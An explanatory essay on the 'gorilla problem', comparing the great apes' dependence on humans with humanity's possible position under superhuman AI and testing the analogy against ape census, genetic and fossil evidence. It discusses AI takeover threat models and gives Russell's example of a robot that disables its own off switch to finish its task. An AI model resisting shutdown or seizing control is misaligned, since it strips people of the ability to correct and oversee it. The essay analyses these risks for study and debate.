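# The gorilla problem: what the fate of the great apes under human dominance says about humans and superhuman AI

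## The great apes, and how they came to stand for humanity's future

The gorilla problem is the worry that people might one day be in roughly the same position relative to much more capable artificial intelligence (AI) as gorillas are now relative to people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the comparison its best-known early form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humanity would likewise depend on what a superintelligent machine did. He attributed human dominance to brains, since other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws. He also saw one advantage for humans, who get to make the first move, whereas gorillas had no say in what the first humans would be like.

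The name came three years later, when Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, used it in a TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017). He said that the gorillas' ancestors had once produced something more intelligent than their own species, and he imagined today's gorillas holding a meeting about it and concluding that it had been a terrible idea. Russell defines the gorilla problem more carefully in chapter 5 of *Human Compatible* (2019), as the question of "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world that also contains machines of substantially greater intelligence. He writes that gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow."

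Bostrom's sentence is about whose actions determine a species' fate, while Russell's definition is about whether a species keeps its supremacy and autonomy. A species can lose both and still survive, even in some comfort. A gorilla population that grows under armed guard is doing well if survival is the measure, but Russell's problem still fully applies to it.

The biology in Russell's version is loose. The apes that lived around ten million years ago, the date he gives in the book, were ancestors of humans as much as of gorillas, and they did not design either species. Russell grants that the "creation" was an accident. People who build AI choose what to build, so this half of the comparison is weak evidence, and the argument depends on the other half, the present relation between the two species. The writer Matthew Butterick, in *Domination*, suggests that Russell picked gorillas because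 people already see them as intelligent and feel some kinship with them. Butterick also thinks intelligence is the wrong thing to fear. He argues that a machine that could control people by some other route would be just as dangerous and might well be stupid.

The argument does not depend much on the choice of gorillas. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a magazine article drawn from his book, Russell used chimpanzees to answer Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*. Kelly had argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits, but that this has done them no good, since they survive because humans let them.

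The worry about superhuman machines is older than the comparison with apes. Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, raised it twice in 1951. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, he said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". In *Can digital computers think?*, which the BBC broadcast on 15 May of that year, he considered switching off the power at strategic moments. Even if that worked, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Turing didn't mention apes, but he referred to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which, as *Human Compatible* recounts, the enemies of machinery warn that people will come to rank no higher relative to machines than "the beasts of the field" do relative to people.

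Bostrom and Russell used gorillas where earlier writers had used beasts in general. This makes the comparison easier to check, because there are census figures for gorillas, their causes of death are known, and people have spent decades trying to save them.

### What the words mean

Andy Fitch, interviewing Bostrom in *Letter from Utopia*, offers a working definition of superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues that AI will not overtake human intelligence at a single moment, because machine abilities are so uneven. By the time a system is good at everything, it will already be far ahead of people at many things.

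Misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users do not want, and it need not be hostile to anyone. In the TED talk, Russell gives the example of a robot whose only objective is to fetch the coffee. The robot works out that it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so it disables its own off switch. Its owner gave it the goal but left out everything else the owner cared about. Russell compares this to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got his wish, which turned his food and relatives to gold too.

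A group is dependent when its survival is determined more by another group's choices than by its own. It is autonomous to the extent that it can decide where and how it lives, how it breeds and what becomes of it. Bulan, a female orangutan in the Jantho reserve in northern Sumatra, has a good deal of freedom, but the orangutans there have very little autonomy as a group. According to Mongabay's *Orangutan Day* (2026), conservationists released her into the reserve after she was rescued from wildlife traffickers. Seven years later, in July 2026, she gave birth in the wild, the tenth confirmed birth to a released orangutan there. Bulan goes where she likes from day to day, but people decided on her capture, her release and the borders of her forest. The head of the provincial conservation agency said that such successes can continue only if the habitat stays protected.

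### The living great apes and their numbers

The great apes are the gorillas, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Biologists put humans in the same family, though everyday usage leaves them out. Excluding humans, there are seven living species, and a few subspecies are important enough to name separately.

There are two species of gorilla, each with two subspecies. The eastern subspecies are the mountain gorilla, which lives in highland forest around the borders of Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and Grauer's gorilla, the largest of the four, which lives only in eastern Congo. The western subspecies are the western lowland gorilla, by far the most numerous, and the Cross River gorilla, which survives in small numbers on the border of Nigeria and Cameroon. Chimpanzees live in patches from Senegal to Tanzania. Bonobos, their closest relatives, live only south of the Congo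 River. Orangutans live in Asia, with one species on Borneo and two on Sumatra. Scientists described the second Sumatran species, the Tapanuli orangutan, only in 2017.

Apes in thick forest are rarely seen, so surveyors mostly count traces. In a nest count, they walk straight lines through the forest and count the new sleeping nests that apes build each evening. They then convert the number of nests to a number of apes, using how many nests an ape builds per day and how many days a nest lasts. In a genetic count, they collect dung, identify each animal by its DNA, and estimate how many animals they have missed from how often the same ones turn up again.

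With both methods, the estimate can change even when the number of apes doesn't. If surveyors assume that a nest lasts 80 days and it really lasts 100, the forest holds a fifth fewer apes than they reported, and the next team to measure nest decay properly will report a decline that never happened. A team that surveys a new valley raises the estimate by adding apes that were there all along.

In the table, the figure for Grauer's gorilla comes from the Wildlife Conservation Society (WCS), the charity that led the survey. The two Sumatran figures come from Indonesia's Ministry of Forestry, as reported in Xinhua's *Survey shows Sumatran orangutan population decline amid conservation challenges* (2026). The mountain gorilla total is the sum of two censuses. The other figures are rounder and come from the Red List, the register of extinction risk kept by the International Union for Conservation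 of Nature (IUCN), and from the research it is based on.

| Great ape | Estimate | Date and method | Trend | Red List category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain gorilla | 1,063 | Censuses of 2015–16 and 2018; ground sweeps and DNA from dung | Rising | Endangered |
| Grauer's gorilla | 6,800 | 2021; field surveys, including areas once out of reach | Well below the 1990s; steady in some strongholds | Critically Endangered |
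| Western lowland gorilla | About 316,000 | 2018; nest counts extended with a habitat model | Falling | Critically Endangered |
| Cross River gorilla | Fewer than 300 | Nest surveys and DNA from dung, various years | Falling | Critically Endangered |
| Chimpanzee | Several hundred thousand | Many separate nest surveys, various years | Falling | Endangered |
| Bonobo | At least 15,000–20,000 | 2016; nest counts from part of the range | Falling | Endangered |
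| Bornean orangutan | Roughly 57,000–105,000 | 2016; rival estimates from nest counts and models | Falling | Critically Endangered |
| Sumatran orangutan | 11,694 | Ministry survey, 2021–2023 | Down nearly 20% since 2011 | Critically Endangered |
| Tapanuli orangutan | 716 | Ministry survey, 2021–2023 | Falling | Critically Endangered |

Critically Endangered is the worst Red List category for species that still survive in the wild. The range for Borneo spans two serious estimates from about the same time, which differ by nearly a factor of two.

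Grauer's gorilla is the clearest case of an estimate that rose without population growth. The worldwide estimate went from 3,800 to 6,800 after teams surveyed the Oku forests, which fighting had kept closed to them. The Wildlife Conservation Society (WCS) reports that gorilla numbers in Oku and the highland part of the neighbouring national park had stayed fairly stable for twenty years, so the extra gorillas were already living there. A WCS-led paper from 2016 had found a fall of almost 80% since the mid-1990s, which implies a starting population of between 17,000 and 19,000. Compared with that, 6,800 is still a loss of around 60%, if the figure for the 1990s was sound.

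The Indonesian figures also need care. Gunawan (2026), in *Sumatran, Tapanuli orangutan populations down nearly 20%, Forestry Ministry says*, applies the decline to both species, whereas Xinhua reports a decline since 2011 for the Sumatran orangutan only. Scientists still classed the Tapanuli apes as Sumatran orangutans in 2011, which may explain the difference. Gunawan also reports that the deputy forestry minister blamed fragmented habitat and natural disasters, including the floods and landslides of late 2025. Those floods can't have contributed to the measured decline, because surveyors finished counting in 2023.

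In November 2025 Cyclone Senyar set off tens of thousands of landslides in Batang Toru, the Tapanuli orangutan's main forest. Scientists used satellite images to map about 8,300 hectares of damaged forest, then combined the map with figures for orangutan density. They estimated that 58 orangutans had died, or about 7% of the species, according to Terra Daily's *Climate change-fuelled storm decimated world's rarest great ape*. The estimate isn't based on a count of bodies, and some apes may have escaped while others may have starved later. Two months before the storm, researchers had confirmed a previously unknown group of Tapanuli orangutans in a swamp forest some 32 kilometres to the west, as Mongabay reports. The population figure of 716 predates both events, so it leaves out the newly found group and still includes the apes killed in the storm.

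### Why losses take so long to make good

Great apes breed very slowly. A female gorilla has her first infant at about ten and another roughly every four years. Chimpanzees first give birth at thirteen or fourteen, and then every five or six years. Orangutans first give birth at about fifteen and wait seven or eight years between births, among the longest intervals of any mammal.

These ages limit how fast ape populations can grow. If a female gorilla bears six infants in her life, three of them daughters, and one daughter dies before she can breed, the mother leaves two breeding females in her place. The population then doubles each generation, which for gorillas is about twenty years, so it grows by about 3.5% a year. This rough estimate is high because it assumes that every mother lives through her breeding years. Orangutans start breeding later and have fewer young, so their maximum is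 nearer 2%.

A population's doubling time in years is about 70 divided by its annual percentage growth rate. (A quantity growing at a steady rate *r* doubles after about ln 2 ÷ *r* years, and ln 2 is about 0.69.) A population growing at 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and one growing at 2% doubles in about 35.

If the landslides, caused by a few days of rain, killed 58 of the 716 Tapanuli orangutans, 658 remained, not counting the newly found group. At 2% a year, the best growth the species could hope for, and with no hunting or further loss of forest, they would need between four and five years to get back to 716. Doubling from 658 would take until about 2060. At 1%, which may be closer to what a damaged forest allows, recovery would take more than eight years and doubling would take until almost the end of the century.

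The rule also works for shrinking populations. The Sumatran orangutan population fell by nearly 20% between 2011 and the recent survey, or about 2% a year, and at that rate it halves in roughly 35 years. It doesn't take much killing to cause such a decline. If births exceed natural deaths by at most 2% a year, killing two orangutans in every hundred each year stops all growth, and killing four in every hundred halves the population in about 35 years. Surveyors would struggle to detect the decline, because the error in a single nest count can easily exceed several years of such losses.

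## How the argument runs from gorillas to superhuman AI

AI researchers often call the reasoning behind the gorilla problem the second species argument. The phrase comes from Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, a long essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform well on a wide range of tasks, including new ones. Ngo writes that humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If AI became better than people at the tasks that keep people in control, and didn't want to obey them, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. He divides the argument into four premises:

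1. People will build AI that is much more intelligent than they are.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with human goals.
4. The development of such AIs would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo claims only that there is a significant chance of all this unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments about AI risk, reconstructs the reasoning differently. The version in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) runs roughly as follows:

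1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive and coordination abilities.
2. Another "species" with abilities superior to those of humans would therefore dominate humans in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be such a species.
4. So AI will dominate humans.

Ngo mentions other species in the lead-up to his argument, as a reason to think that capability brings control, but not in his premises. The AI Impacts version relies almost entirely on the comparison with animals and leaves out the AI's goals, so an AI that dominated people while sharing all their goals would satisfy every line. A longer version in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) concludes that the future "will lose most of its value", which doesn't follow without a premise about the AI's goals. AI Impacts has such a premise, but in a separate argument on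 its list, about competent agents whose goals conflict with human welfare.

### What the apes can support

The ape case is relevant to the argument's step from capability to control. Grace, Young and Hart state this step as a checkable claim that when humans and other animals want the same land, humans tend to get it. The gorillas' history is good evidence that a more capable group can end up controlling a less capable one without planning to.

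The gorilla comparison is no evidence that anyone will build superintelligent AI, which is a forecast about engineering. It also cannot show that AI will have goals of its own, or that those goals will be bad for people. Humans have wants that no gorilla gave them because, as Heylighen (2026) explains in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, natural selection eliminated organisms that failed to keep themselves alive, leaving those with a built-in drive to survive. A thirsty animal looks for water, whereas a river in a drought does nothing to refill itself. Heylighen argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are more like the river because they produce text for others, take their goals from the user's prompt, and have no motive of their own to preserve themselves, dominate anyone or compete for resources.

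If Heylighen is right, the comparison with apes could be correct about power but wrong about motivation. But Ngo expects AI to have goals because he thinks training often reinforces goal-directed behaviour, and he expects some of those goals to grow larger in scope. Heylighen's argument is strongest for a chatbot waiting for a prompt and weaker for a system whose developers have rewarded it, over many long tasks, for reaching an outcome by whatever steps work. A group can also do a lot of harm without any drive to dominate, as when a company clears a forest because it wants the timber.

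In his conclusion, Ngo worries that his arguments about AI goals rely too much on anthropomorphism, and he notes that human success took a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as intelligence. He is most confident that people will build much more intelligent AI. He ranks the premise about control second, then misalignment, then autonomous agents with large-scale goals, each conditional on the premises before it. The ape comparison therefore supports the premise about control, which he already thought fairly secure. If each of the four premises had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the ape evidence made the premise about control certain, that chance would rise only to about 51%.

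Public disagreement about AI is mostly over questions that the comparison with apes doesn't help answer. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. They then paired opposing arguments and traced each disagreement to its root. About 40% of the roots were disputes about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. Twelve speakers argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. Six of the opposing arguments were that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is designed by people rather than evolved. One podcast's guests aren't a fair sample of experts, but the same dispute divides Heylighen and Ngo.

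### From intelligence to power

Critics dispute even the premise that apes do support. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not clearly dominated them in any sense. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2021) makes the same point with chimpanzees, which are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* adds that chimpanzees share their forests with leopards, which kill them fairly often. So more intelligent species do not always control less intelligent ones.

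A common reply is that intelligence brings power only above some threshold, and that humans are the only animals to have crossed it. The forum post suggests something like this. The reply preserves the argument about humans but makes the argument about AI harder to support, because being smarter than people may not be enough. There would have to be another threshold above the human level, and the post leaves open whether one exists. Commenters proposed several things that might amount to one: software can copy itself in minutes, it doesn't age, and a single system could be an expert in every field at once. These suggestions are reasonable, but none has a precedent among apes.

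The term "cognitive abilities" is also a problem, since a calculator is better than any human at sums but has no power over anyone. Carlsmith therefore lists the abilities he means, such as planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. He accepts that intelligence has many dimensions, as Kevin Kelly argued against Russell, but replies that houses do too, and a mansion can still be preferable to a shack. Ngo avoids the problem by writing about AI that is better at the particular tasks by which humans keep control. The step from ability to power is then almost true by definition, and the difficult question becomes whether anyone will build AI that good at those tasks.

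The most damaging objection is that humans owe their power more to culture than to individual intelligence. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from knowledge that other people worked out and passed on, and from coordination with millions of strangers. David Chapman, quoted in a comment on the forum post, says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that important technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through culture rather than a rise in innate intelligence. Carlsmith thinks that a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee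 in many environments.

If that is right, we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat cleverer than one person to outdo a whole society. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, perhaps the most gifted scientist of his time, was one of them. But Grace doesn't think the objection makes AI safe. Her best guess is that AI will be better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating, which could leave it in a stronger position than the simple story about brains implies. She is less sure that AI will have access to unwritten knowledge, or that people will grant it the rights, jobs and money through which humans exercise power. The objection does refute the slogan that the smartest animal wins, but not the more careful claim that groups gain power by being better at thinking, sharing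 knowledge and acting together. The fate of the apes supports that claim, since gorillas lost their forests to whole societies with markets and machinery.

Another objection, from a commenter on the forum post, uses the Hawk–Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain why animals often settle contests without serious fighting. Two animals compete for something worth *V*. Doves share it with each other but give way to hawks. When two hawks meet, they fight, and the loser suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by *C*. If hawks make up a share *p* of the population, a hawk's expected payoff from a contest is *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*, and a dove's is (1 − *p*)*V*/2. These are equal when *p* = *V*/*C*. If *C* is five times *V*, the population settles at one hawk in five, and only one contest in 25 is a fight. This result doesn't depend on how clever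 the animals are, and a player who visibly commits to never backing down can beat a more rational opponent.

The restraint depends on *C*, though. A stag gives way because its rival could hurt it. A gorilla can do almost nothing to a company clearing its forest, so *C* is close to zero for the company, and it has little reason to give way. The commenter's point holds only while people can do serious harm to an AI.

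In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, the newsletter writer Mike Brock (2026) objects to podcast guests who describe what humans can do to animals and then invite the audience to imagine being the animal. He wants the host to ask which properties of the animal the guest is attributing to the software, and how anyone established them. Listeners get "a picture of helplessness" from the gorilla, he writes, but don't learn which capacities would put people in that position. Meanwhile, he argues, the guest slides from software that is better at a task to software that is smarter in general, then to software that can pursue a future of its own choosing.

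Brock is right about the podcast version of the argument. In the 2015 radio interview he cites, Bostrom goes straight from machines that exceed human intelligence to machines that could be very powerful relative to people. Brock's essay is less fair to the longer versions. Ngo does describe a route to power, through superhuman intelligence, technology and coordination, and he says the outcome depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, what limits people place on them and how well people cooperate. But all of these points can be debated without the gorilla comparison, which is roughly what Brock wants.

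Carlsmith had conceded much of this five years earlier. He calls the argument from apes "suggestive, but far from airtight", and his main reservation is that people, unlike the apes, will shape what they build. He still argues, more modestly, that intelligent agents have already transformed the planet and that anyone about to release much more powerful ones should be careful. His estimate of the risk comes from a separate six-premise argument that doesn't involve animals. In April 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. In a 2024 essay he cut the second species argument down to a single premise, that AGI would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion, "That's scary." He likes this version as an intuition pump when he has only two sentences to explain the risk.

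### What a single case can prove

In an argument by analogy, people infer that two things that share some features will share another. The argument is strong only if the shared features produced the additional one in the known case. Humans are more intelligent than gorillas and ended up in control, but they also have language, skilful hands, large societies, accumulated technology and, as Ngo says, a strong drive to survive. All these traits came together in one species, so nobody can remove them one at a time to see which mattered.

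Even as a single case, the gorillas can refute the claim that one species could never take over another's future, or could do so only on purpose. But one case can't tell us how probable a takeover is, because there is no count of the times when a much more capable group appeared and didn't take over. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* tries to address this by collecting many historical cases in which a smarter and better organised newcomer remade a place to suit itself. That helps, but the collection's value depends on how the cases were chosen, and conquests are easier to remember than encounters that didn't lead to one.

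The apes provide much more than one case of how a dominant species treats others once it has control. The seven species live in many separate populations, in countries with different laws, incomes and wars. Some populations have grown while others have collapsed, so researchers can compare them and ask why. But all of this evidence comes from a single dominant species, humans, and it applies to AI only if control has already passed to it.

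### Four claims inside one comparison

People use the gorilla comparison to make several different points, and they often confuse them. For example, *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes Russell on the gorillas' lack of a future to support the claim that humans would probably lose an adversarial contest with a far smarter machine. But Russell's passage is about the gorillas' dependence on people, which would be just as great if every human wished them well.

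If ape populations in similar forests fared very differently because people behaved differently around them, that would be evidence that the apes' fate depends on people. It would count against this if ape numbers rose and fell with the fruit crop and the birth rate whatever people did. Some cases are hard to classify, such as the cyclone that hit the Tapanuli orangutans. Nobody chose the cyclone, but a species spread over more forest would have lost a smaller share of its population.

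Another claim is that the stronger group can do great harm without malice. Testing it means sorting the harm by motive, and four motives cover most of what people do to animals:

- *Side effect*: the person wants nothing from the victim and has nothing against it. The example in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) is an anthill that builders destroy to make way for a motorway.
- *Use*: the person wants something from the victim, such as its meat. People keep pigs in cramped cages, the same work points out, because they like bacon.
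- *Retaliation*: the person is answering damage that the victim did, as when a farmer shoots an ape that has been eating the crops.
- *Hostility*: the person wants the victim gone. Governments that paid bounties for dead wolves, in order to rid whole regions of them, were hostile in this sense.

These differ in what would end the harm. The ants would be safe if the motorway took another route, and the pigs would be safe if people stopped eating pork. The farmer might stop shooting apes if a fence kept them out. A government that wants no wolves at all would have to give up that goal. Apes are a good precedent for the worry about AI that has nothing against people if side effects and use account for most ape deaths, but a poor one if retaliation and hostility do.

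Many AI researchers fear that an AI might remove people because people could switch it off. This fear fits the scheme awkwardly. It counts as hostility here because the AI would be removing people deliberately, though it need not hate them. Bostrom asked why chimpanzees hadn't flicked humanity's off switch, and answered that humans can anticipate threats and plan around them. But chimpanzees have never come close to trying, so we can't learn from their history how a dominant species treats a weaker one that might be able to switch it off.

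Partial preservation is the claim that the stronger group keeps some of the weaker group and loses the rest. Census figures fit this claim, since mountain gorillas are increasing while most other great apes are declining. But the figures support it only if people's efforts to protect the apes explain the difference. If the surviving apes are just the ones nobody has reached yet, they will be lost later. AI Impacts raises a related objection from politics, that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. This is a fair objection to the view that extinction is automatic. It is less reassuring about dependence, because no ape population has won independence from humans, whereas colonised peoples were as capable as their rulers and could learn to use the same weapons and institutions.

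The last claim is that a group can survive without autonomy. It would gain support if the apes doing best were those whose movements, medical care and breeding people manage most closely. Apes that had flourished unmanaged for decades would count against it. This claim is the closest to Russell's definition of the gorilla problem. A census can't test it, because the count would be the same whether the gorillas or the park authorities decided where the gorillas lived.

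## When the apes declined, compared with when humans became powerful

Most of the ape losses that researchers can tie to people came long after human brains grew. If superior intelligence had been enough to give humans control over the apes, ape numbers should have begun to fall much earlier. The reasons for the delay affect how much a period in which a more capable AI does no harm should reassure us.

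The human line separated from that of chimpanzees and bonobos between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, according to *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*. Brain volume in the human line then roughly tripled, mostly within the last two to three million years. The oldest fossils usually assigned to *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old, and those people already had brains about as big as those of people today.

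Most of the Asian dates in the table come from *Orangutans venture out of the rainforest and into the Anthropocene* (Spehar, Sheil and colleagues, 2018). The gorilla dates before 1950 come from genetic studies.

| When | Humans | Great apes |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 million years ago | Line separates from that of chimpanzees and bonobos | Apes live in both Africa and Asia |
| From 2–3 million years ago | Brains begin to grow | Orangutans and the giant ape *Gigantopithecus* live in Asia |
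| About 300,000 years ago | *Homo sapiens* appears in Africa | *Gigantopithecus* dies out 295,000–215,000 years ago |
| About 100,000 years ago | Foragers, few in number | Eastern gorillas begin a long decline |
| 70,000–45,000 years ago | People reach Southeast Asia and start hunting orangutans | Orangutans still live from southern China to Java |
| 24,000–12,000 years ago | Light spears with bone points spread towards the end | Orangutans vanish from about 80% of their range |
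| 12,000–2,000 years ago | Farming begins and spreads | Grauer's gorillas increase |
| 2,000–200 years ago | Iron tools and larger farms reach inland Borneo | Bornean orangutans decline |
| 18th and 19th centuries | Colonial trade and guns | Hunting of Bornean orangutans probably intensifies |
| Since 1950 | Population more than triples; industrial demand for timber, crops and minerals | Most populations fall; mountain gorillas recover from the 1980s |

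If the steep modern decline began in 1950, it has lasted 76 years. That is about 0.0013% of the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated, and 0.025% of the time since *Homo sapiens* appeared. If those six million years were compressed into one day, *Homo sapiens* would appear 72 minutes before midnight, farming would start just under three minutes before midnight, and the steep decline would take up the last second.

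The starting date is 1950 partly because hardly anyone surveyed apes before then. The share is still tiny with earlier dates. It is 0.005% starting from the arrival of colonial guns in about 1750, and 0.4% starting from the first orangutan losses 24,000 years ago.

### Estimating past populations from living genomes

Geneticists estimate how many gorillas lived 100,000 years ago from the DNA of living ones. An ape inherits two copies of each stretch of DNA, one from each parent, and both descend from a single ancestral copy. In a small population that ancestral copy is usually recent, because there were few animals to descend from. With *N* breeding animals there are 2*N* copies in each generation, so the chance that two copies come from the same one in the generation before is 1/(2*N*), and on average their common ancestor is 2*N* generations back. Both copies pick up mutations over those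 generations. If *μ* is the mutation rate per DNA letter per generation, the two copies should differ at a fraction of about 4*Nμ* of their letters.

This *N* is the effective population size, the size of an idealised, randomly mating population with the same genetic diversity. It is usually well below the headcount. In eastern gorillas the two copies differ at about 6.5 letters in every 10,000, and with a mutation rate of 1.25 per 100 million letters the formula gives an *N* of 13,000. This exceeds the number of eastern gorillas now alive because it is an average over a very long past.

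To get a history of population size instead of an average, geneticists use a method called PSMC (pairwise sequentially Markovian coalescent). For each of many thousands of stretches along one animal's genome, it estimates how long ago the animal's two copies shared an ancestor. If unusually many stretches trace back to the same period, the population was small then.

Prado-Martinez, Sudmant and Kidd (2013), in *Great ape genetic diversity and population history*, used PSMC and related methods to estimate the past population sizes of apes and humans from 79 apes and nine humans. Chimpanzee populations rose and fell at different times. The eastern ones peaked first, the central ones 200,000 to 300,000 years ago, and the western ones about 150,000 years ago. No event in human history matches the timing of all these changes. For much of the past, humans were also scarcer than central chimpanzees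 and western lowland gorillas. The long-term effective population size was 14,000–28,000 for African humans, compared with 24,000–49,000 for the chimpanzees and 27,000–54,000 for the gorillas.

Each range spans a factor of two because geneticists were unsure of the mutation rate, and halving the assumed rate also doubles every date. A decline that seems to start 50,000 years ago may have started 100,000 years ago, so nobody can match it to a particular human invention.

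Xue, Prado-Martinez and colleagues (2015), in *Mountain gorilla genomes reveal the impact of long-term population decline and inbreeding*, sequenced 13 eastern gorillas, seven of them mountain gorillas, and compared them with published genomes of western gorillas. The populations of both eastern subspecies had been shrinking for about 100,000 years. Their latest estimated effective sizes were about 270 for mountain gorillas and 290 for Grauer's gorillas. The two copies of a mountain gorilla's genome are typically identical along 34% of their length, compared with 14% in a western lowland gorilla. Some of the identical stretches are as long as expected if its parents were half-siblings.

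No one knows what started this decline. At the height of the last ice age, 26,000 to 19,000 years ago, dry savannah replaced much of the Congo basin's forest. Xue and colleagues think this may have triggered a collapse in western gorillas, but the eastern decline began much earlier. Early hunters could have contributed, but there is little evidence either way because archaeologists have studied Africa's tropical forests less than any others in the world (*Tropical forests in the deep human past*).

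The eastern gorillas' population curve resembles that of the Neanderthals before they disappeared. But the gorillas have survived for thousands of generations at low numbers, and inbreeding may have helped by making the worst mutations rarer. Inbred animals more often inherit two copies of the same harmful mutation, and those with the worst mutations die or fail to breed. The decline also wasn't continuous. Grauer's gorillas increased between about 7,500 and 2,500 years ago, when forest was expanding, according to a reconstruction from maternally inherited DNA in *Significant loss of mitochondrial diversity within the last century*.

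### What genomes cannot show about recent centuries

These methods work worst for the period when people did most of the damage. Two hundred years is about ten gorilla generations. In a population with an effective size of 10,000, the chance that two copies of a stretch of DNA share an ancestor within ten generations is 10/20,000, so only one stretch in 2,000 carries any information about the last two centuries. A crash also takes a long time to show up as lost diversity. A population with effective size *N* loses a fraction 1/(2*N*) of its diversity per generation, or 0.05% if *N* has fallen to 1,000. Most of the decline in Grauer's gorillas has happened since the 1990s, not much more than one generation ago, and a geneticist who could sample only living animals could easily miss it.

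Another problem is that it is often unclear whether large mammals now living in small, scattered populations became separated recently or long ago (Thalmann, Wegmann and colleagues, 2011, *Historical sampling reveals dramatic demographic changes in western gorilla populations*). When groups rarely exchange migrants, their genes can show signs of a population crash even if total numbers have stayed the same.

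Museum specimens avoid some of these problems because they allow a direct comparison between dates. In *Historical Genomes Reveal the Genomic Consequences of Recent Population Decline*, van der Valk, Díez-del-Molino and colleagues (2019) sequenced seven Grauer's and four mountain gorillas collected between 1910 and 1962, and compared them with modern animals. Modern Grauer's gorillas had about 20% fewer sites at which their two DNA copies differ. They also had more long stretches where the two copies are identical, which come from recent mating between relatives, and more mutations likely to damage proteins.

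A 20% loss in four or five generations is far too fast for a large, freely mixing population. The formula above gives that rate only for an effective size of about ten. More likely, Grauer's gorillas now breed within small, cut-off groups. Some of the museum animals also came from local populations whose diversity was lost when they died out. In mountain gorillas the difference was only 3%, which could easily be chance because there were only four old genomes. Mountain gorillas had been few for so long that they had less diversity to lose, and their numbers recovered within a few generations.

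### The early losses in Asia

*Gigantopithecus blacki*, the largest primate known, stood about three metres tall and weighed 200–300 kilograms. Its fossils, four lower jaws and almost 2,000 loose teeth, come from caves in southern China. In *The demise of the giant ape Gigantopithecus blacki*, Zhang, Westaway and colleagues (2024) used six techniques to obtain 157 dates from 22 caves, and placed the extinction between 295,000 and 215,000 years ago. Pollen from the caves shows that the forest had already become more open and seasonal. The older teeth have sharp bands of strontium and barium, which suggests a varied diet through the year. The bands are blurred in teeth from nearer the extinction, which the team interprets as a sign of a poorer diet and chronic stress. *Pongo weidenreichi*, an extinct orangutan found in the same caves, coped much better because it could switch foods and use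 more open country.

Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that early humans were involved. *Homo sapiens* reached mainland Southeast Asia at least 70,000 years ago, which on present evidence was long after *Gigantopithecus* had died out. *Homo erectus* had lived in the region for about a million years by then, but probably did not hunt large animals efficiently. The evidence against hunting is limited, since nobody has found a *Gigantopithecus* bone from below the jaw that might show butchery marks. Still, *Gigantopithecus* is a strong case of an ape that died out because the climate changed, so a falling ape population isn't by itself a sign of human pressure.

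The decline of orangutans is harder to explain. They once ranged from southern China to Java, but by 12,000 years ago they survived only on Borneo and Sumatra. The climatic explanation is that the last ice age broke up the forest and left too little fruit for such a large animal, while smaller gibbons and macaques survived. By the time the forest returned, the sea had risen, so orangutans couldn't walk back to places such as the Malay Peninsula. Spehar and colleagues object that orangutans had survived earlier ice ages of similar severity. Around Niah Cave in northern Borneo, pollen shows several shifts between rainforest and open vegetation over 50,000 years, and orangutans lived through most of them.

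People at Niah were killing orangutans perhaps 45,000 years ago. But light bone-tipped spears, which could reach animals in the trees, became common in the region only about 12,000 years ago. Tree-living primates made up about 15% of the animal remains at Niah before 35,000 years ago, and between 23% and 49% around the time these spears spread. Orangutans breed so slowly that even light hunting could have reduced their numbers.

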